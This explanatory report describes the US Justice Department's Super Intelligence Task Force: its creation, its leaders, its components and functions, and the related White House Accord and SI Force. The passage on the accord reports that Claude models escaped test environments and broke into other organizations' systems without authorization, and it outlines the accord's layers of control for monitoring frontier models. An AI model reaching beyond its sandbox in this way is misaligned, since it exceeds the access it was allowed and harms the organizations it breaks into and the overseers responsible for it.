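# The US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force: structure and mandate under the October 2026 memorandum

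## Background: the Justice Department and the federal government's turn to "Super Intelligence"

The Super Intelligence Task Force (DOJ-SITF) is a US Department of Justice body that coordinates federal enforcement against the misuse of artificial intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026, and the department announced it on 5 November. Two of Blanche's subordinates, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, according to a news report that draws on the department's press release (Novak, 2026).

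"Super Intelligence", or SI, has been the executive branch's official term for artificial intelligence since 29 September 2026. It covers all AI, not only systems that surpass humans. The Justice Department's task force is separate from the White House's Super Intelligence Force (the SI Force), which has its own leaders and coordinates AI policy across the federal government. President Trump announced the SI Force nine days before Blanche signed the memorandum.

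### The Justice Department and the force of a memorandum

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the United States in lawsuits. It also runs the FBI and several other investigative agencies. The 93 US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in the country's judicial districts, bring most federal prosecutions. Specialized divisions in Washington, such as the Criminal Division and the National Security Division, take on cases that cross district lines or need particular expertise. The department calls these divisions, bureaus and offices its components. Several components can open a case on the same group of hackers, so someone has to decide which one leads.

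The Attorney General, a member of the cabinet, heads the department. The Deputy Attorney General ranks second and usually oversees the criminal side from day to day, including the US attorneys and the FBI. The Associate Attorney General ranks third and usually oversees the civil side, which includes the Civil Division and the Antitrust Division. Congress set the order of succession by statute, and the Associate takes over if neither of the other two is available. But the Attorney General mostly decides how to divide work between the Deputy and the Associate, and can change that division.

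Federal law assigns nearly all of the Justice Department's functions to the Attorney General, who can delegate them to any officer or component of the department. An Attorney General can therefore use a memorandum to create a task force, assign people to it, require prosecutors to consult it before they bring charges, and tell them which cases to prioritize, all without a vote in Congress. The next Attorney General can cancel these arrangements just as quickly.

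Drug sentencing shows how much such a document can matter. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told prosecutors to leave drug quantities out of the charges against certain low-level, nonviolent defendants so that mandatory minimum sentences would not apply. Jeff Sessions rescinded that policy in 2017, and Merrick Garland adopted a similar one in 2022. How long a defendant spent in prison could depend on which memorandum was in force, even though none of the three changed the drug laws.

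An Attorney General cannot create a crime. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that a federal court can punish an act only if Congress has first made it a crime. An Attorney General's reading of a statute also does not bind judges. In 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law were violating the federal Controlled Substances Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) that he had no authority to decide that. Only Congress can appropriate money, so a task force without its own appropriation has to use the budgets and staff of existing components. The October memorandum can therefore change the odds that a company or individual is investigated, but not what is illegal.

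### Federal AI policy before the new name

The Justice Department was dealing with AI well before anyone in government called it "Super Intelligence" (SI). In December 2025, Trump issued an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that led to the department's AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. That task force was set up to challenge state AI laws in court and has since merged into the Super Intelligence Task Force.

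A second order deals more directly with crime. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In Section 4, he directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order rules out mandatory federal licensing or preclearance for AI models. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

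By the summer, the administration had more or less settled on making requests of companies that build AI and prosecuting people who commit crimes with it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took a similar line at the UN Security Council on 23 September. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, notes that he argued there against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation, and highlighted American work on law enforcement tools against harmful uses of SI.

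### The executive order of 29 September

Trump proposed the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly, then put it to a vote on Truth Social, his social network. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Within about a week of the UN speech, on 29 September, Trump made the name policy by signing Executive Order 14434, which the White House published the same day as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Stanciuc, the order cites no consultation other than the vote.

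Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The rule applies to correspondence, websites, press statements, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording until they are amended, according to Wiley Rein. Neither an executive order nor an Attorney General's memorandum can rewrite a statute, so the government now uses "SI" in its press releases while enforcing laws that use "AI". Within days of the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term.

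For the time being, Trump gave "Super Intelligence" (SI) the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress wrote into Title 15 of the US Code, at section 9401(3). His January 2025 order on American AI dominance had used the same section to define "AI" (Federal Register, 2025). The statute defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*). It adds that such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

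That takes in a great deal of ordinary software. Consider an email spam filter:

- People set the objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox.
- The filter takes in messages, along with the labels that users attach when they mark something as junk.
- An automated process turns those examples into a statistical model of what junk looks like.
- The filter applies the model to each new message and decides where to put it.

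Filters of this kind, which date from the 1990s, meet every element of the definition. So do banks' card-fraud alerts, online shops' recommendations and the arrival times in map applications.

It is less clear which simple systems the definition covers. A thermostat satisfies the first sentence because it makes decisions that influence a real environment toward a goal a person chose, but it doesn't fit the second because it builds no model of anything. Whether that excludes it depends on whether the second sentence sets a requirement or only describes typical systems, and the wording could support either reading. The definition sets no minimum for computing power or generality and makes no comparison with human ability, so a spam filter qualifies as Super Intelligence just as the most capable model on the market does.

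The breadth of this label probably matters less to prosecutors than it seems to. Fraud statutes apply whether a swindler uses a language model or a telephone. If a case does not depend on an AI statute, the label would mostly affect which office learns of it.

The borrowed definition is supposed to be temporary. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI in legislative language. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the proposal must also address whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the Title 15 definition. Wiley Rein expects the changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, where the Title 15 definition comes from, as well as the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorize federal AI research and standards work.

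The 60-day deadline, counted from the signing, passed on 28 November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Kratsios met it. The absence of a public draft would not prove that he missed it, since a draft can stay inside the White House for some time before anyone outside sees it. Either way, the Title 15 definition stands until Congress acts.

### The White House Accord

On the day of the order Trump also signed an agreement with six technology companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, alongside Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its core, which is four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose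 systems):

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
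4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The clause about hacking followed recent incidents in AI testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

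The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of AI safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

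Prosecutors cannot enforce the accord. A company that skipped its outside audit would be breaking a promise to the president, which is not in itself illegal.

### The SI Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Force on Sunday, 4 October, in a post on Truth Social. Its task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America keeps its lead in SI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Trump added that the force would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It also handles the government's dealings with outsiders, including consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

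Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering
- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

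The four report directly to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Both accounts can be correct if Vance and Bessent belong to the SI Force but don't lead it.

None of the SI Force's four leaders holds a post in the Justice Department. Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, comes closest to the department's work, but it brings civil cases and cannot prosecute crimes. This leaves an obvious gap in criminal enforcement. Blanche's task force handles criminal enforcement from inside the Justice Department, and dealing with the SI Force is one of its functions.

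### The dispute over the name

The administration defends the change by arguing that "artificial" undersells the technology. Trump has said that the word makes AI sound fake, and Mills quotes him as saying, "It is not fake. It's actually amazing." The White House adds in its fact sheet, as Stanciuc summarizes it, that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. That name goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth.

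Critics answer that the replacement term already had a meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), a report from the week before the order, describes it as an existing term of art. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human ability across essentially every domain, and the idea is central to arguments about whether anyone should build such AI. On 23 September, days before Trump made the term official, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence. They meant only that type of AI, but under the executive branch's definition their proposal would appear to ban even spam filters.

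Wiley Rein warns of complications if federal usage diverges from that of international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs, which all still use the term "AI". Liam Lafferty, a software company founder whom Mills cites, argues that the rebranding distracts from accountability, privacy and security.

Others object that the term is simply political. Stanciuc points out that Trump has renamed a gulf, a lake and a technology. Novak, who is openly hostile to the president, calls the new name a "desperate attempt to rebrand" and predicts that technology executives will drop it once they no longer need Trump's favor. That prediction rests on a guess about the executives' motives.

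The criticism that the name is confusing is the stronger of the two because it holds whatever Trump's motives were. The administration's argument concerns the word "artificial". Even if that argument is right, it is no reason to choose a replacement that already meant something else in the same field. The harm is limited for now because the legal definition has not changed, but readers who don't know this background will probably misunderstand the task force's name.

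Trump has asked Congress to write the term into law. The request looks unlikely to succeed. Novak reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress convenes in January. Without a statute, a later president could restore "AI" with another executive order.

### From the order to the announcement

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Trump signs Executive Order 14434; Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord |
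| 4 October | Trump announces the SI Force |
| 13 October | Blanche signs the memorandum creating the task force |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces the task force |

Blanche signed the memorandum two weeks after the order. The department announced the task force 23 days later, two days after the elections.

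## Who leads the task force and who belongs to it

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the task force. The department named both men when it announced the task force on 5 November, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which draws on the press release. In a second release, on 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) called Weiss a co-chair. Neither account lists Attorney General Blanche as a member.

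If the October memorandum makes Blanche a chair as well, the title would change little, because everyone on the task force already works for him. He also signs its most important documents. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that the corporate guidance of 3 December was a memorandum from Blanche, issued in coordination with the task force.

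### What each chair controls

The two posts have similar titles but very different ranks. Woodward holds the department's third-ranking job, which requires Senate confirmation. Besides the Civil and Antitrust Divisions, he normally oversees the Civil Rights Division and the Environment and Natural Resources Division, and he can give orders to their heads.

Weiss is on the staff of the Deputy Attorney General, who usually oversees the department's criminal work. Associate deputies handle particular subjects for the Deputy and have no divisions of their own. Weiss can press the Criminal Division to take a case, but he needs the Deputy or Blanche to back him if the division's head refuses.

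That backing can matter a lot, because the Deputy's office controls some hiring as well as legal decisions. Under the Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorneys Offices Staffing Priorities* (2025), many US attorneys' offices seeking an exemption from the hiring freeze had to explain why they couldn't fill the job with an existing employee. The request then went to the Deputy's office for approval. A US attorney who needs that office's approval to hire prosecutors has a reason to cooperate with Weiss.

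The chairs' public statements differ somewhat in emphasis. In the December release, Woodward talked about encouraging companies to adopt AI and making the department's assessments predictable. Weiss talked about how companies should control AI, such as by limiting what AI agents may do, monitoring them in real time and welcoming independent testing. In November he had also called for "vigorous internal controls", according to J News Network. Press offices usually help write such statements, so they are weak evidence of a disagreement.

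### Joining civil and criminal work

The task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Choosing one chair from each side of the department makes sense because the same conduct often leads to both criminal and civil cases.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI billing tool that its executives know exaggerates patients' diagnoses so that Medicare pays more. Prosecutors could charge the executives with health care fraud, while the Civil Division could sue the company to recover the money. If the two teams don't talk, both may interview the same witnesses, or the civil lawyers may settle before the prosecutors know how much money is missing. A civil suit can also hurt a criminal case, because it lets defendants demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Prosecutors often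 ask a judge to pause the civil suit for that reason.

Woodward can tell the Civil Division to wait, and Weiss can take the matter to the Deputy if prosecutors are moving too slowly. Either can start talks between the two teams without the other's permission. A dispute over which case should go first would presumably go to the Deputy, who helps the Attorney General supervise the whole department, and then to Blanche if the Deputy can't settle it.

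The chairs can't remove every barrier to sharing evidence between civil and criminal lawyers. Evidence that a grand jury gathers is secret, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) that the department's civil lawyers need a court order to use it in a civil suit. Prosecutors can more easily get evidence that civil lawyers have collected. A team that expects both civil and criminal cases therefore has good reason to plan the civil investigation early, before the grand jury collects the most useful documents.

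### The components and the cases they would bring

The list of components that the October memorandum names as members is unconfirmed, but the targets the department announced in November are a reasonable guide to who has to take part. According to J News Network, those targets are foreign states and the groups they sponsor, transnational criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The FBI and five divisions have the most obvious roles in such cases.

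**The FBI** investigates federal crimes but does not prosecute them. Victims reported $20.9 billion in 2025 losses from cyber scams to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (Greig, 2026, *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*). The real total is higher because many victims never file a report. If a gang used cloned voices to impersonate people's relatives, FBI agents would connect complaints from different states, trace the payments and bring the evidence to prosecutors.

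**The Criminal Division** prosecutes computer intrusions, organized crime and many other federal offenses. Its computer crime section would be an obvious choice to handle a case against hackers who use AI agents to break into company networks. In 2024 its child exploitation section joined prosecutors in Wisconsin in a case against a man accused of using an image generator to produce thousands of sexual images of children.

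**The National Security Division** handles espionage, terrorism, export control violations and hacking by foreign governments. Some of its recent cases involve AI. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. In December 2025, prosecutors announced a case in Houston over exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China and other prohibited destinations.

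Blanche created the new **National Fraud Enforcement Division** while he was acting Attorney General, and its core mission is to pursue people who steal or fraudulently misuse taxpayer money, according to the Department of Justice's *Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche Issues Memorandum*. It also works with the agencies that run benefit programs. Its mission would cover a ring that used AI to invent thousands of applicants for unemployment benefits, with matching photographs and documents.

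**The Civil Division** represents the government in lawsuits and recovers money that contractors and health care providers obtain through false claims. It could sue a contractor that sold an agency an AI system and lied about how well it worked. Suits against states over their AI laws, which the task force inherited from the AI Litigation Task Force, are also civil cases.

**The Antitrust Division** enforces competition law. In 2024 it sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords used the company's rent-recommendation software to share private data and keep rents high. The parties proposed a settlement in November 2025. Companies that let a shared AI system set their prices could face a similar suit. The division can also bring criminal charges against competitors who agree to fix prices, so Woodward's side of the department has criminal as well as civil authority.

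### Components with a weaker claim to a seat

The Civil Rights Division could have a large role in AI enforcement, because employers, lenders and landlords use software to choose among applicants. In 2022 the department settled a case with Meta over an advertising system that allegedly steered housing ads according to users' race and sex. But the government often can't show that anyone intended such software to discriminate, so it has to rely on "disparate impact", the rule that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. Even with a seat on the task force, the division would probably not bring many discrimination cases under this administration.

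In 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions created an earlier task force, the Cyber-Digital Task Force, to review how the Justice Department dealt with online threats. Its membership went well beyond prosecutors. The memorandum that set it up gave seats to the Criminal and National Security Divisions and the US attorneys, and also to the Office of Legal Policy and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties.

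A privacy office would be useful on an AI task force too. Prosecutors who want to know what an AI agent did may need its conversation logs, which can contain medical questions, business secrets and messages from people unconnected to the case. Privacy specialists could help decide how much of that material to request and how long to keep it. They can still advise prosecutors without a seat on the task force, but only when asked.

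### How US attorneys' offices take part

The task force needs the US attorneys' offices whether or not they are formal members. These offices bring most federal prosecutions, and their prosecutors know the local judges and FBI agents. In the Ding case, which shows the usual division of labor, the FBI investigated, the US attorney's office in San Francisco led the prosecution, and lawyers from the National Security Division helped.

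Several offices can often claim the same AI crime. If a gang abroad uses servers in Virginia to defraud people in Ohio and Texas, prosecutors in all three states may have grounds to bring charges. The task force's work includes settling such overlaps among components and prosecutors' offices, according to the Polish news report *USA chcą kontrolować superinteligencję. Jednostka do walki z przestępczością* (Geekweek Interia).

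The task force's policy also reaches offices that have no representative on it. Robinson notes that the December guidance went to every component head and every US attorney. A prosecutor in a small district who has never handled an AI case is therefore supposed to ask a company the same kinds of questions that a specialist in Washington would ask.

The department previously put the Deputy's office in charge of supervising its task force on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and coordinating with the US attorneys. That task force included the National Security Division lawyers who were already leading the investigations, so it began with a team and open cases. Weiss could coordinate AI cases with the US attorneys in the same way, but he shares the leadership with an official from outside the Deputy's office.

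### Staff, money and reporting lines

The department did not disclose how many people the task force will have or what it will cost, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. It is taking over the AI Litigation Task Force's employees, records and ongoing work, according to Geekweek Interia. Those employees' work was challenging state laws, which is different from tracing hackers or building a fraud case. Unless the task force adds its own investigators and prosecutors, it will have to rely on other parts of the department for most criminal work.

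Several of the rules for membership are also unconfirmed:

- who appoints each component's representative
- how often the representatives meet
- whether anyone works for the task force full time
- whether the task force has a budget of its own or an end date

How much a task force can do depends partly on its members' rank and workload, and on whether it has its own budget. A representative who runs a section of the Criminal Division can assign lawyers to a case the same day, whereas a junior lawyer has to ask a supervisor first. A member who keeps a full caseload in their home division tends to put that work first, because that division decides on promotions. Without its own budget, the task force has to persuade a component to pay for needs such as expert witnesses and computer forensics, which can be expensive in AI cases.

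Under the 2018 memorandum, the Deputy Attorney General appointed the chair from among the department's senior officials, and the group had until the end of June to report to Sessions. It published its report that July. With a deadline like that, outsiders can easily check whether a task force has done anything. The Super Intelligence Task Force has produced one public document so far, the December guidance, which came out 51 days after Blanche signed the October memorandum.

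Formally, one chair, Woodward, assists both the Attorney General and the Deputy, and the other, Weiss, works for the Deputy, who reports to the Attorney General. The task force is also the department's main link to the White House's SI Force, and Blanche describes its work as a partnership with Jay Clayton, whom he calls the SI Force's chair. That link doesn't give Clayton authority over prosecutors, but it gives the White House a regular way to make its priorities known.

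Another new body has a claim on the same people as the task force. On 19 November the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced the Threat Disruption Center, which works against foreign scam networks. TRM Labs, which supplies the center's technology, told Greig that the center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and had identified 101 new fraud networks. Many scammers now use AI, so the two bodies will probably want the same FBI agents for some of the same cases.

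### Concerns about the leadership

Before joining the department, Blanche defended Trump in the prosecution over classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, and Woodward defended Walt Nauta, Trump's aide and co-defendant. The task force could have to investigate any of the six large technology companies whose chiefs have just signed an accord with Trump, so people will reasonably ask whether its leaders would approve a case that the president did not want. Representing a client doesn't prove lasting loyalty, though, and defense lawyers often become good prosecutors.

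Woodward's critics have pointed to the Antitrust Division, which the Associate's office oversees. The department fired Roger Alford, a deputy head of the division, in July 2025. The next month he accused Woodward and another official of favoring well-connected lobbyists in the settlement of the department's suit to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. The department replied that it had settled only on the merits.

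Woodward has since defended the role of political appointees in antitrust cases. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports his argument that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. He is right that appointees may overrule career lawyers, since federal law gives the department's powers to the Attorney General rather than its staff. But Alford's accusation was about the reasons for a decision, which may be bad even when officials have the authority to make it.

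The same distinction applies to the task force. Its chairs may lawfully tell prosecutors to drop a weak case against an AI company, but outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from a favor because the department rarely explains why it didn't bring charges. The new Congress may try to find out why. Novak expects its Democratic majorities to start investigations that could make cooperating with Trump look like bad business for technology executives.

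### Concerns about capacity

The department has also considered cutting staff in some of the offices most important to AI cases. In the Department of Justice's *Soliciting Feedback for Agency Reorganization Plan and RIF* (March 2025), Blanche, then the Deputy Attorney General, asked component heads for their views on a reorganization and layoffs. The proposals included staff cuts in the Criminal and National Security Division offices that handle foreign bribery, counterintelligence and export controls, according to the *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department* from Justice Connection, an advocacy group that opposes Blanche. Lawyers who work on counterintelligence and export controls bring the cases over stolen AI secrets and smuggled chips. The proposed cuts may not have been carried out.

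The Civil Division has also lost lawyers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that 69 of about 110 lawyers in its Federal Programs Branch had left or planned to leave. That branch defends the administration's policies in court and doesn't prosecute AI crimes, but the division has to fill such gaps with lawyers who could be working on other civil cases, including ones about AI.

The department presented its 2025 reorganization as part of the president's drive for a more efficient workforce. Merging two AI task forces fits that aim, because one group can avoid duplicate work and share what it learns. But a merger doesn't replace an experienced export-control prosecutor who has left. Both chairs, however, were still in their posts on 3 December, a month after the elections.

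## The six functions, one by one

Press accounts describe six functions for the task force. Geekweek Interia, whose Polish-language report has the most detail, covers them in this order:

1. Handle and coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI.
2. Resolve overlaps between components and US attorneys' offices.
3. Serve as the department's main link to the White House's SI Force.
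4. Prepare guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI.
5. Assess whether companies have adequate safeguards.
6. Advise on future AI rules.

The wording and order of the functions in the October memorandum are unconfirmed. Counting criminal and civil enforcement separately gives seven functions, so Blanche may have divided the work differently.

The verbs used to describe the six functions matter more than the number of functions. An official who can *direct* a case can order a prosecutor to file charges or to wait. One who can only *coordinate* can bring everyone together and press them to agree, but they may refuse. An official who *advises* gives an opinion and leaves the decision to someone else.

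### Criminal and civil enforcement

The press accounts don't make clear how much power the task force has over cases. Dille reports that it will coordinate the department's enforcement efforts. Geekweek Interia reports that it will coordinate prosecutors and investigators, but also that it will be "conducting and supervising" criminal proceedings. The Polish word translated here as "conducting", *prowadzenie*, can also mean "leading", so the English original might be "conduct", "direct" or something weaker.

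The difference between directing cases and coordinating them would matter when a prosecutor disagreed with the chairs. A US attorney might want to accept a quick guilty plea from a man who sold cloned voices to scammers, while the task force wants him to testify against his suppliers first. If the chairs can direct cases, they can tell her to hold the plea, but if they can only coordinate, she can listen to their objections and still sign the deal.

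Blanche could lawfully give the chairs the stronger power because he can delegate his authority over US attorneys. But the task force has no known criminal prosecutors of its own, so regardless of the memorandum's wording, it will probably leave most charges to the US attorneys' offices and the divisions and coordinate their work.

It is also unconfirmed when prosecutors have to tell the task force about a case. This could matter more than the verb, because the task force can't coordinate a case it doesn't know about. The department already has similar rules. For example, prosecutors must consult the Criminal Division's computer crime section before they bring charges under the main federal hacking law.

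A similar rule for "SI cases" would be hard to apply because the official definition of SI is very broad and many ordinary fraudsters now use chatbots to write their emails. If prosecutors had to report every such case, the task force would be overwhelmed with routine fraud cases. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as requiring reports only when an AI agent carried out the crime or an AI company is a suspect.

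### Overlaps between offices

Prosecutors call the second function deconfliction, which means settling which office leads when several are investigating the same people or conduct. Without it, one office may arrest a suspect whom another was using to find the rest of the group, or two offices may offer the same witness different deals.

The department's recent reorganization has made such collisions more likely. *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*, a Law360 article by Gibson Dunn lawyers, warns that the new National Fraud Enforcement Division's mandate overlaps with other mandates, and predicts parallel investigations and disagreements among prosecutors. AI fraud would add to the problem because the Criminal Division's computer crime specialists may want the same cases.

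Poor coordination between US attorneys' offices can also hurt defendants. Under department policy, a US attorney cannot sign a plea agreement that binds another district without written approval from the US attorney there. Someone who pleads guilty to an AI scam in Ohio may therefore face new charges in Texas over other victims of the same scheme. A task force that knew about both investigations could get the two offices to negotiate one agreement.

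Geekweek Interia writes that the task force will "resolve" problems of overlapping authority. "Resolve" could mean that the task force has the power to decide these disputes, or only that it mediates them.

### An invented case: three offices and one break-in

In this invented case, AI agents break into Larkfield Medical, a maker of hospital equipment in Pittsburgh, and copy its designs and its customers' passwords. The agents work through rented servers in Phoenix. Three offices open investigations:

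- **The US attorney's office in Pittsburgh** has the victim and a suspect, a programmer who is about to fly from a country that won't extradite him to Spain, which will.
- **The US attorney's office in Phoenix** has an informant in the hackers' private chat and wants three more months to identify the other members.
- **The National Security Division** suspects that a foreign intelligence service hired the group and wants to keep watching it.

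Two US attorneys' offices and the National Security Division learn of each other's investigations when an AI company receives three demands for the same account's logs. The task force calls a meeting. Federal prosecutors can share grand jury evidence with each other for criminal enforcement without a court order, so the two US attorneys' offices can compare evidence within days. The National Security Division will withhold its classified material from anyone without the right clearance.

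A joint team would solve much of the problem. Pittsburgh could prepare the court case, because most of the witnesses live there, while Phoenix handled the informant and the National Security Division handled the classified evidence. Each office would keep part of the case, so all three might well accept the arrangement.

The programmer's flight is a harder case. If Spanish police arrest him, the rest of the group will probably scatter, and they may work out who the informant is. If nobody arrests him, he may never again visit a country that would send him to the United States. The Pittsburgh office wants the arrest, the other two offices don't, and they have until Thursday to decide.

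If the memorandum lets the chairs direct cases, they can settle the dispute. If it doesn't, Weiss would take the dispute to the Deputy Attorney General, who can exercise nearly all of the Attorney General's powers and could order the Pittsburgh office to wait. Pittsburgh's US attorney could then appeal to Blanche, who could overrule her, but only the president could fire her if she held a presidential appointment.

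| Question | What the task force could do by coordinating | Who would decide if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who requests the AI company's logs? | Combine the three demands into one | The Deputy |
| Which office leads? | Propose a joint team | The Deputy, or Blanche on appeal |
| Should Spain arrest the programmer? | Set out both sides' reasons | The Deputy, or Blanche on appeal |
| Can prosecutors use foreign intelligence wiretaps at trial? | Prepare the request | Blanche, the Deputy or, if Blanche has designated him, the head of the National Security Division |
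| Can the trial take place in Pittsburgh? | Collect evidence of where the crime occurred | The court |

Giving the task force the power to issue orders would change the first three rows but not the last two. Congress specified in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act which officials can authorize the use of foreign intelligence wiretaps in a criminal case, and neither of the task force's chairs is among them. The Constitution generally requires a trial to be held where the crime took place, so the task force can't send a case to whichever office has time for it.

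Larkfield sells to veterans' hospitals and has certified that its network meets federal security standards. If the certification was false, the Civil Division may want to sue. Larkfield's lawyers would then probably tell the company to share less with the FBI, just when agents need its records. Woodward could tell the Civil Division to wait until the FBI has the records.

### The strike force of 2023

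The Justice Department has created similar bodies before. In February 2023, it and the Commerce Department launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep American technology away from hostile states (Department of Justice, *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*). According to WTTL's *Justice and BIS / Export Enforcement Task Force*, its leaders were Matthew Olsen, head of the National Security Division, and Matthew Axelrod, Commerce's head of export enforcement. Fourteen US attorneys' offices took part.

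The strike force combined powers that neither department had alone. Commerce issues export licenses and has agents who can recognize suspicious shipments, but only federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The Justice Department counted 14 criminal cases in the strike force's first year, and in 2024 it credited the strike force with coordinating the case against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer.

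Those numbers don't show how many of the cases prosecutors would have brought without the strike force. One of the first cases the department announced was against Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer accused of stealing the company's self-driving car technology. FBI agents had searched Wang's home in June 2018, nearly five years before the strike force existed, and he flew to China the same day. Better coordination in 2023 could not speed up that investigation or bring him back.

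The Super Intelligence Task Force has one clear advantage over the strike force because Blanche can settle any dispute between his own components. On the strike force, Olsen couldn't give Axelrod orders, and only the White House had authority over both their departments. But Blanche can't order Commerce to provide its export experts or the Department of Homeland Security to lend its agents. According to the Department of Justice, he mentioned working with "interagency partners" in December, but he didn't name them.

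### The link to the SI Force

The task force is the department's main link to the SI Force. It can pass information and arrange meetings, but neither body can give the other orders. The SI Force's own powers are vague. The day after Trump announced it, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that he hadn't said what powers it would have or who would oversee it.

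Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, also oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and this link could help with investigations. If those agencies saw a foreign group testing an AI tool against American water utilities, Clayton could alert the task force, which could warn the FBI and the US attorneys in the affected districts. He was previously the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, so he knows what investigators and prosecutors would need.

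The task force might in turn tell the SI Force which crimes are growing or where prosecutors find the law inadequate, which is ordinary policy work. A question from the SI Force about a particular investigation would go beyond that, especially if the investigation were into a company that signed the White House Accord.

### Could the White House influence a case?

The department has had written rules on White House contacts since 1979. Attorney General Merrick Garland issued the latest published version in July 2021, and *Congressional and White House Relations*, a chapter of the department's staff manual, reprints it. Officials may tell the White House about a pending or contemplated investigation only if doing so is important for the president's duties and appropriate for law enforcement.

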